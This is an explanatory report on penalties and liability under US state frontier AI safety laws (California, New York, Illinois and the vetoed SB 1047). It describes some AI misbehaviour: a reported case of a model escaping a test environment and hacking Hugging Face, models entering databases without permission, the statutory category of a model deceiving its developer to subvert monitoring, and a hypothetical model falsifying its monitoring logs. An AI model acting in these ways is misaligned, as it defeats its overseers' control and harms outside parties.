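# Civil penalties and liability for frontier AI developers under US state safety laws

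## Duties, penalties and liability in frontier AI law

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies build them. Since 2025, three US states have placed safety duties on those companies. The first was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes the Illinois act as the first to require yearly independent third-party audits.

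A legal duty matters to a company largely because of the consequences of breaking it. In American law, these may be a payment to the state, a payment to victims, a court order or a criminal conviction. The type of consequence determines who can bring a case, what they must prove and how early they can bring it.

### Who sues, and who receives the money

| Sanction | Who brings the case | What that party must prove | Where the money goes |
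|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A public official, often the state attorney general | That the defendant more likely than not broke the statute; no victim need have lost anything | The state |
| Damages | The person harmed | A loss, the defendant's part in causing it and, usually, the defendant's carelessness | The person harmed |
| Injunction | A public official or a private party | Unlawful or dangerous conduct that is under way or likely | Nowhere: the court orders the defendant to do something or to stop |
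| Criminal fine | A public prosecutor | Every element of a crime, beyond reasonable doubt | The government |

Some claims for damages fall under strict liability, which means the defendant must pay if the person harmed proves the harm and its cause, even if the defendant was careful.

A state can seek several remedies in one lawsuit. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, damages and disgorgement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Disgorgement is the surrender of profits made through wrongdoing.

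In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty under SB 53. CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that Illinois lawmakers gave their attorney general the same exclusive power and added an amendment stating that the bill does not create a private right of action, which would let private citizens sue.

California made one exception, for whistleblowers. An employee whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The employee has to show only that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case is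 pending. These protections give no claim to a bystander injured by a model, who would have to sue under older law.

### A false logbook and an explosion

On 31 May 2017, Didion Milling's corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, exploded and killed five workers. Grain dust can explode, and federal safety standards required the company to run a housekeeping programme that kept it from building up. Employees signed a logbook for each scheduled cleaning. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Corn Milling Company Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements*, employees had signed for cleanings in the first week of May that nobody had carried out. Workers had also made false entries since at least 2015 in the log for the equipment that filtered dust from the air. Didion pleaded guilty to falsifying both sets of records.

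To prove a false entry, an investigator needs the logbook and evidence that the cleaning did not take place. The May entries were false from the day employees signed them, about twelve days before the blast, and would have been false even without the fire. A penalty suits this kind of wrong because the state doesn't have to measure a loss or trace a cause. The explosion is harder to deal with because someone has to establish what ignited, whether more cleaning would have prevented it, and what each death and injury is worth in money. These questions belong in a claim for damages, which nobody can bring until there are victims.

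Didion agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine and $10.25 million in restitution, which a criminal court orders a defendant to pay to victims and which serves much the same purpose as damages. In a separate settlement with OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, the company agreed to pay $1.8 million in penalties and make extensive safety improvements (OSHA, *Didion Milling Inc., agrees to pay $1.8M in penalties*, 2023). The false entries were simple to prove once investigators had them, but finding them was harder, and prosecutors did not obtain their indictment until May 2022, five years after the explosion.

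### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish, report or tell the truth, for example by keeping an honest log. A substantive safety duty, such as a duty to control dust, applies regardless of what the company has written about its own practices.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly imposes disclosure duties. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also issue a transparency report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks it finds in its internal use of such models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading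 statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable statement made in good faith does not violate this rule.

The requirement that a large developer "comply with" its framework, as well as publish it, is harder to classify. It lets the state seek a penalty for what the company did, even if everything it published was true when written. But the company wrote the standard. The legislature listed ten topics that a framework has to cover, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), and left the developer to decide how to approach each one. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to penalties under this requirement by making few commitments.

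A general duty of care appears only in the bill's findings, where legislators wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Findings explain why a legislature acted and can guide a judge interpreting the text, but the penalty clause does not cover a failure to take due care. Legislators chose this restraint deliberately, and Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace: the companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it.

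### The California definitions

Whether any of these duties applies depends on a few defined terms, starting with "frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

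A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to train one. A **large frontier developer** is one whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Funding does not count as revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue is not "large". Illinois uses the same two figures. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

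**Catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

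The legislature excluded risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price also does not count as property damage.

A **critical safety incident**, the event that a developer must report, is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
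- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If a developer loses control of a model and no damage results, the developer has to report it only if the deception clause also applies. The definition for whistleblowers is somewhat wider because it includes thefts of weights that damage property.

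### Acting before anyone is hurt

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguished three stages at which the law can intervene: before a dangerous act, after the act but regardless of harm, and after harm. An inspector who refuses to let a restaurant open intervenes before the act. A city that fines a hotel for operating without sprinklers, even though no fire has broken out, intervenes after the act regardless of harm, and so does a state that penalises an AI developer for not publishing a framework. Damages are imposed after harm. Shavell listed injunctions, which can be used before or after an act, as a tool of private parties, but states also seek them. California, for example, has asked for one against OpenAI.

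The best time for the state to act depends partly on who knows more about the danger. Shavell argued that if the state cannot tell how dangerous an act is, it does better to wait, because harm is itself evidence of danger. In his example, an official who cannot estimate the chance that someone will step on an exposed live wire can still charge the owner after someone does. By the same reasoning, the state does better to act early when it knows more than the private party.

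Frontier AI fits this scheme badly. Developers know more about their models than any state agency does, which is a reason to wait for evidence of harm before regulating. Yet the harm these laws are meant to prevent starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in losses, so a state that waits for such evidence would act only after a catastrophe. A company may also be unable to pay for a loss that large. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists inability to pay among four considerations that decide between liability after harm and regulation before it. The other three are differences in knowledge, the chance of escaping suit and administrative cost.

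There is also little experience to learn from. Regulators know what to forbid in grain handling because grain dust has exploded many times, but a frontier model that contributed to a disaster on the statutory scale would, as far as the public record shows, be the first to do so. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which a legislature may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early but leaves the public exposed if it waits. Enforcers face the same problem in individual cases. Most of the conduct the attorney general learns of will not yet have hurt anyone, so the state must either prove a formal breach or persuade a judge about a harm that has not happened.

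Paperwork breaches are easier to penalize, but penalties for them can miss the danger. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that in 2006 the federal Environmental Protection Agency fined West Fertilizer, a plant in Texas, $2,300 for failing to update its risk management plan. The company's 2011 filing dealt only with ammonia and did not anticipate a fire or explosion. The plant exploded in 2013, injuring more than 260 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings* noted that the substance that exploded, ammonium nitrate, was not on the list of chemicals that the agency's rule covered. The agency was able to fine the company seven years before the explosion, without having to show that anyone had been hurt, but the planning duty it enforced did not extend to ammonium nitrate.

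### Dates

- **2024:** California's legislature passes SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53; Newsom vetoes it.
- **June 2025:** Newsom's expert working group recommends transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.
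- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **May 2026:** The Illinois House passes SB 315 by 110 votes to 0.
- **1 June 2026:** Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT.
- **6 July 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315; its first duties begin in January 2027 and most of the others in January 2028.
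- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI announces that its AI had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, by the account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
- **September 2026:** California's Attorney General announces an investigation, as reported by Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.
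- **16 November 2026:** California sues OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

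## Penalising broken disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois

The penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois cover much the same conduct. A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own frontier AI framework. The clauses do not penalise releasing a dangerous model, so a developer that meets these duties owes nothing under them, even if its model later contributes to a disaster.

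### The case for "trust but verify"

The approach dates from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom had convened. Singer and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". California's legislators credited the group by name in the findings of SB 53.

Defenders of disclosure duties first point to how fast the technology changes. A legislature that requires a particular test or safeguard has to guess which ones will matter by the time the law takes effect, and may need another full session to correct a wrong guess. Singer and colleagues observe that in the first year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission, which had previously been hypothetical risks. Developers can change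 their frameworks more easily than a legislature can change a statute. They must review these frameworks at least once a year, and can rewrite them at any time if they publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change.

The approach also relies on the companies' own expertise. The California Legislature noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily by 2025, but not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. SB 53 made that practice mandatory and added a penalty. Without a penalty, a company could ignore its framework if it became inconvenient just before a launch, while a rival that followed its own framework would bear the delay alone.

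Supporters expect disclosure to help legislators write better laws later. Developers send state agencies incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's agency must report anonymised, aggregated incident data to the governor and legislature every year from January 2028, along with any recommended changes to the law. Illinois's agency must do the same from January 2029.

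This part of the case depends on incident reports containing useful information, and there is reason to doubt they will. Late in SB 53's passage, legislators narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025). The state's records may therefore never include a loss of control that causes no harm. Singer and colleagues, who support the approach, say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

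Some people who are usually wary of regulation also support mandatory disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws.

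Some of this support is less independent than it looks. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is an author of both the California and Carnegie reports and now works at Anthropic, a company the laws cover. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. An endorsement alone doesn't show whether a company supports a law because its duties are sensible or because they cost little.

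The supporters also do not think disclosure will always be enough. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter" in governing advanced AI. Newsom convened a second panel of experts in autumn 2026. On 18 November it recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving this to the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If legislators agree, developers will no longer choose the standards the state holds them to.

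### California's four triggers

The other two states built their penalty clauses on California's. Under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces it, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document" that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids;
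- fails to report a critical safety incident as the act requires; or
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

Because the first trigger uses the word "compliant", the Attorney General can sue over an inadequate document as well as a missing one. For example, a framework with nothing on the security of unreleased model weights would omit one of the ten required topics. A framework that covers the topic in one vague sentence is harder to challenge. Committee staff at the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer would comply even if its framework disclosed that it does very little.

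The rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The good-faith exception, which legislators added late in the bill's passage, covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable. An executive who has not looked at a model's safety test results may sincerely believe that the model passed, but announcing that it did is probably not reasonable.

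The good-faith exception covers only statements. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run five tests before each release, but a software fault stops one from running. The developer reasonably believes that it ran all five and says so. The exception protects that statement, but the developer has still failed to comply with its framework, and the fourth trigger has no exception for honest mistakes. The developer can argue only that the violation was not severe.

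The rule on modifications may give developers another defence. Because a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, the version on its website can lag behind the version it is using. A company that skips a promised test could say that it had already changed the framework and was about to publish the change. The Attorney General would then need internal records to show when the company decided to make the change. If the company had meanwhile told the public it was following the published version, the rule on false statements might apply instead.

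Neither the clause nor the act's definitions explain "severity". A judge could consider how long the failure lasted, whether it was deliberate, how large the company is or how much danger the public was in, and these considerations can conflict. For example, reporting a near-catastrophe one day late is a much shorter failure than leaving the list of supported languages out of a transparency report for a year, but it involves far more danger. California's clause has been in force only since January 2026 and the other two take effect in January 2027, so courts have had little opportunity to settle these questions.

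### New York's clause and its registration office

New York's legislators have repealed the original text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with a version much closer to California's law. The penalty clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), has the same four triggers as California's. The amount depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the sums in an earlier version of the bill. The attorney general brings the case, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

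New York has stricter requirements for the framework itself. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A vague sentence that satisfies California's requirement might therefore make the framework non-compliant in New York. Both states have the same good-faith exception for statements.

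New York's penalty clause also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for harm resulting from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. That argument is not a defence to a charge of late reporting, because none of the four triggers requires harm. It could matter when a judge weighs severity, or in a separate lawsuit over the harm.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, administers the act. The office's registration portal dates from November 2026, before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. The statement must give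 the company's legal identity, addresses, major owners and three points of contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands.

If a company does not file, or does not correct false information in its filing, the office can charge it $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty. The office can also collect any unpaid share of the costs. It must first give notice and hold a hearing, but it does not need the attorney general to bring a lawsuit. A company would have to remain unregistered for 1,000 days before the daily charge reached the $1 million maximum for a single first violation.

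The office also receives incident reports, so the attorney general, who has the power to sue, isn't the first to see them. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the office must review each report and consider sending it to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to send every report. If the office treats a late filing as an administrative matter, the attorney general may never learn of it.

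### Illinois's clause and its annual audit

Illinois, like New York, sets penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, depending on severity. The proceeds go into a dedicated Attorney General fund. The penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same four triggers and adds a fifth, a large developer's failure to have an independent third party audit its compliance. The clause uses California's wording for the framework, without New York's "in detail", and has the same good-faith exception for statements. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028.

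The audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year the developer hires an auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

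The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, identify material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general can ask for access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details from the copy it provides.

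The fifth trigger applies when a developer does not have an audit. A company whose auditor finds ten deviations has met the duty to have one, and the findings do not themselves trigger a penalty, but they may help the attorney general prove another violation. If the auditor reports that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, the state has a written account of the breach from someone who saw the internal records. In the other two states, the attorney general would need to learn of the breach from an employee, the company or an investigation.

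The audit covers only the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident on time, except to the extent that its framework describes how it handles incidents.

Auditors may also be less independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The Illinois rules on payment prevent a company from buying a favourable result outright, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. Newsom's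 panel suggested that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would address this problem more directly.

Illinois copied New York's registration rules, including the $1,000 daily charge, but requires renewal every year. It may also have copied a drafting error. Both states impose the charge on anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but Illinois defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" without defining "large frontier model". A court would probably work out what legislators meant, though a company contesting the charge could cite the missing definition.

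| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Triggers | Four | The same four | The same four, plus a missing audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first; $3 million for each subsequent one | $1 million for the first; $3 million for each subsequent one |
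| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Charge for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

### What counts as one violation

All three maximums apply to each violation, but neither California nor Illinois defines "violation", and New York's penalty clause does not explain it either. The number of violations can affect the total more than the maximum for each one. In California, a developer could owe up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it could owe up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, if the higher maximum applies to every violation after the first. Five violations could therefore cost up to $5 million in California and $13 million in each of the other two states, while twenty could cost up to $20 million and $58 million respectively.

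The number of violations can be unclear. If a company copies one false sentence from its framework into three transparency reports, that could be one violation or four. If its framework promises a weekly security check and it misses ten in a row, a judge could count one violation or ten. Publishing a required document 90 days late could likewise be one violation or 90.

The New York and Illinois laws charge unregistered companies "for each day" but omit those words from the clause that the attorney general enforces. Courts often infer that a legislature which included a phrase in one part of a statute and left it out of another did so on purpose. On that reading, a late document would be one violation, however late it is. California has no daily charge to compare, so a developer there would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of failing to publish or report something. This inference doesn't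 help with counting repeated sentences or missed checks, which involve several separate acts.

"Subsequent" is also ambiguous. It could mean any violation that follows another, so two violations in the same lawsuit could cost $4 million. Or it could mean a violation by a company that a court has already penalised, on the theory that the higher maximum is for those who ignored a warning. The same two violations would then cost at most $2 million. The text fits the first reading slightly better because it does not mention an earlier judgment, but a developer's lawyers would argue for the second.

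Another gap affects developers that choose to follow federal rules instead. Illinois lets a developer comply with its act by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state agency has designated, and makes failure to meet that standard "a violation of this Act". But the penalty clause applies only to five listed failures, so a developer that breaks a federal requirement matching none of them violates the act without facing a clear penalty.

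### A report that arrives 20 days late

Suppose on the morning of 1 March 2028, engineers at a large developer discover that one of its frontier models, in ordinary internal use, has been falsifying the logs the company uses to monitor it. The deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the event is a critical safety incident in all three states even though nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour rule does not apply because there is no imminent danger to life. The company reports the incident to all three states on 5 April.

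California allows 15 days from discovery, so the report was due on 16 March and is 20 days late. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which ended on 4 March, so the same report is 32 days late there.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 16 March | 4 March | 4 March |
| Days late on 5 April | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
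| Maximum for a subsequent violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Maximum if every late day counted separately | $20 million | $94 million | $94 million |

The third trigger applies even though the company eventually reported, because it covers a failure to report "as required", and the deadline is one of the requirements. If a late report counts as one violation, the three states together could recover at most $3 million from a company with no earlier violations, or $7 million from one with earlier violations in New York and Illinois. Because "violation" is undefined, each day could instead be counted separately, which would raise the combined maximum to $208 million. The contrast with the daily registration charge makes that reading unlikely, at least in New York and Illinois.

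These are maximums, and the company would argue for much less. It could say that the delay caused no harm and that it eventually reported voluntarily. The state could answer that for five weeks officials did not know a model had been deceiving the people responsible for controlling it. The outcome would depend on whether "severity" refers to the delay or to what the company should have disclosed.

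The starting date could also be disputed. If an engineer noticed the strange logs on 1 March but the company's safety team did not confirm the deception until 10 March, the company could argue in California that it discovered the incident on 10 March, making the deadline 25 March and the report 11 days late. In Illinois the reporting period starts when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for a slow internal review. New York's law lists two starting points joined by "or", a determination that an incident has occurred or knowledge of facts that support a reasonable belief, and does not specify whether the earlier or the later one governs.

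A developer that files on California's deadline will miss the other two by 12 days. According to Mondaq, the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice includes every major one. Once the New York and Illinois acts are in force, 72 hours will therefore be the effective national deadline for most incidents. Newsom's panel has recommended shortening California's deadline to 48 hours, which would have made the report in this example due on 3 March.

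### Smaller developers

The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but several duties apply to every frontier developer. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic transparency report, tell the truth about catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. If it hides an incident in which its model caused a death, it breaks the law in all three states, but none of the three attorneys general can seek the million-dollar penalty. They would have to rely on another law that the company had broken.

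California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that such companies might need further legislation later. This explains why smaller developers have fewer duties, but not why nobody can enforce those duties with a penalty. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that small entities can develop models with similar capabilities and potential risks to those of large developers.

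The gap could widen as more models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Only a handful do now, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of their developers may have plenty of investors but little revenue. New York and Illinois may not know who these companies are, because only large developers have to register.

### Lawsuits by employees

The main exception to enforcement by the state alone is for employees who suffer retaliation. Employees also matter to the penalty clauses, because the attorney general often cannot detect from outside that a developer has made a false statement or violated its framework. An AI developer's staff may be the only people who know that it never ran a promised test.

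California's remedy is the most explicit. Besides the favourable burden of proof and possible temporary relief, SB 53 lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, which makes it easier for someone who has just lost a job to find a lawyer. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The rule binds every frontier developer, so for a smaller company an employee's lawsuit may be a bigger threat than anything the Attorney General can do under the act.

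The protection for reporting a danger is the more important addition. California already prohibited retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. But frontier developers have few legal safety duties, so an employee could see a grave danger and have no violation to report. SB 53 also protects employees who report such a danger, but only if their work involves those risks.

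California's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors either. Legislators removed them from the bill late in its passage, according to the California State Assembly's 2025 analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics saw the late amendments as narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards they had sought. Their objection is especially strong for AI companies that bring in outsiders to test their models, since these testers have less job security than employees but may know as much about a model's dangers.

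Illinois protects employees through both its AI act and its older Whistleblower Act. The AI act forbids frontier developers from retaliating against risk staff, bars contracts that would silence them and lets them report through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the act expressly creates no private right of action, and retaliation is not among its five triggers for a civil penalty. An employee who wants to sue would need to use the Whistleblower Act, which legislators amended at the same time to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of AI act violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Whistleblower Act also covers employees outside the risk team.

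New York appears to offer whistleblowers the least protection. Mondaq lists whistleblower protection among the duties common to all three states, but none of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's text of the new article concerns whistleblowers. Employees there would have to rely on the state's general labour law.

Newsom's panel has recommended extending California's protections to contractors, whom legislators removed from coverage in 2025, and to former employees. Legislators can introduce a bill to do so when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026.

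## Penalising unsafe conduct in proportion to the model or the harm

A second view is that the law should forbid unsafe conduct, whatever the developer has disclosed about it, and that the penalty should grow with the stakes. California's legislators adopted this view in August 2024, when they passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) by Scott Wiener, the San Francisco senator who later wrote SB 53. Newsom vetoed the bill, but its text shows what such a law would require of a developer and what a breach could cost.

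### The duties in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning was itself large and cost more than $10 million. Unlike SB 53, it had no revenue test, so a start-up that trained a covered model with its investors' money would have had the same duties as Google.

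Those duties centred on "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
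- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, asked legislators to remove the last item, a catch-all, as too vague, but they kept it. SB 53 later specified a number of casualties, doubled the damage threshold and dropped the catch-all.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol resembled the framework that SB 53 requires, but the developer could not choose how ambitious to make it. Its protections, if they worked, had to be enough to satisfy a duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

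Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. No penalty clause now in force covers releasing a model despite such a risk.

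Reasonable care, the usual standard in lawsuits over accidents, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. SB 1047 listed four considerations for a judge: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None was conclusive, so a company that matched its rivals could still have lost if the judge thought the whole industry careless. A thin protocol would have counted against the developer, unlike a thin framework under SB 53.

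Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model gives precise instructions for disabling water-treatment plants, instructions that are hard to find elsewhere and that rival models refuse to give. The company publishes the finding, breaks no promise in its framework and releases the model anyway. It would owe no penalty under SB 53, but the release would probably have been unlawful under SB 1047. If a user followed the instructions and wrecked a single pump, the Attorney General could have sued for a penalty under SB 1047, even though the damage was far below $500 million.

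The developer's duty concerned the risk of a catastrophe, but the state could seek a penalty without waiting for one, because the penalty clause covered a violation that caused any death, bodily harm, property damage or theft.

### What a breach could have cost

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. The calculation used average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, so the state would not have had to rely on the developer's accounts. The calculation left out salaries, data and failed experiments.

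| Cost of training compute | First violation | Each subsequent violation | Total for three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| Any cost, under SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |

For a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty was $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's. SB 1047's maximum would also have risen automatically as developers trained more expensive models, while SB 53's stays at $1 million until legislators change it.

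A percentage of training cost is an odd basis for a maximum penalty, because what a developer spends may have little to do with how dangerous the model is or how much harm it does. A developer that trained an equally capable model for half the money would halve its maximum penalty. The formula was also unclear for fine-tuned models. If a company spent $10 million adapting a model that someone else had trained for $1 billion, "the cost of the quantity of computing power used to train the covered model" could mean either the $10 million or the combined total. The maximum penalty for a first violation would then be either $1 million or $101 million.

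Damages were the part of the bill that scaled with the harm. The Attorney General could seek them on top of the penalty, along with punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. To prevent developers from avoiding payment, the bill voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to customers in exchange for access to its products. A court could also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and the state could not recover what it was owed as a result.

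Other parties faced penalties with fixed limits. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators who failed to do so faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each subsequent one, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations. The same limits applied to auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

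### The amendments of August 2024

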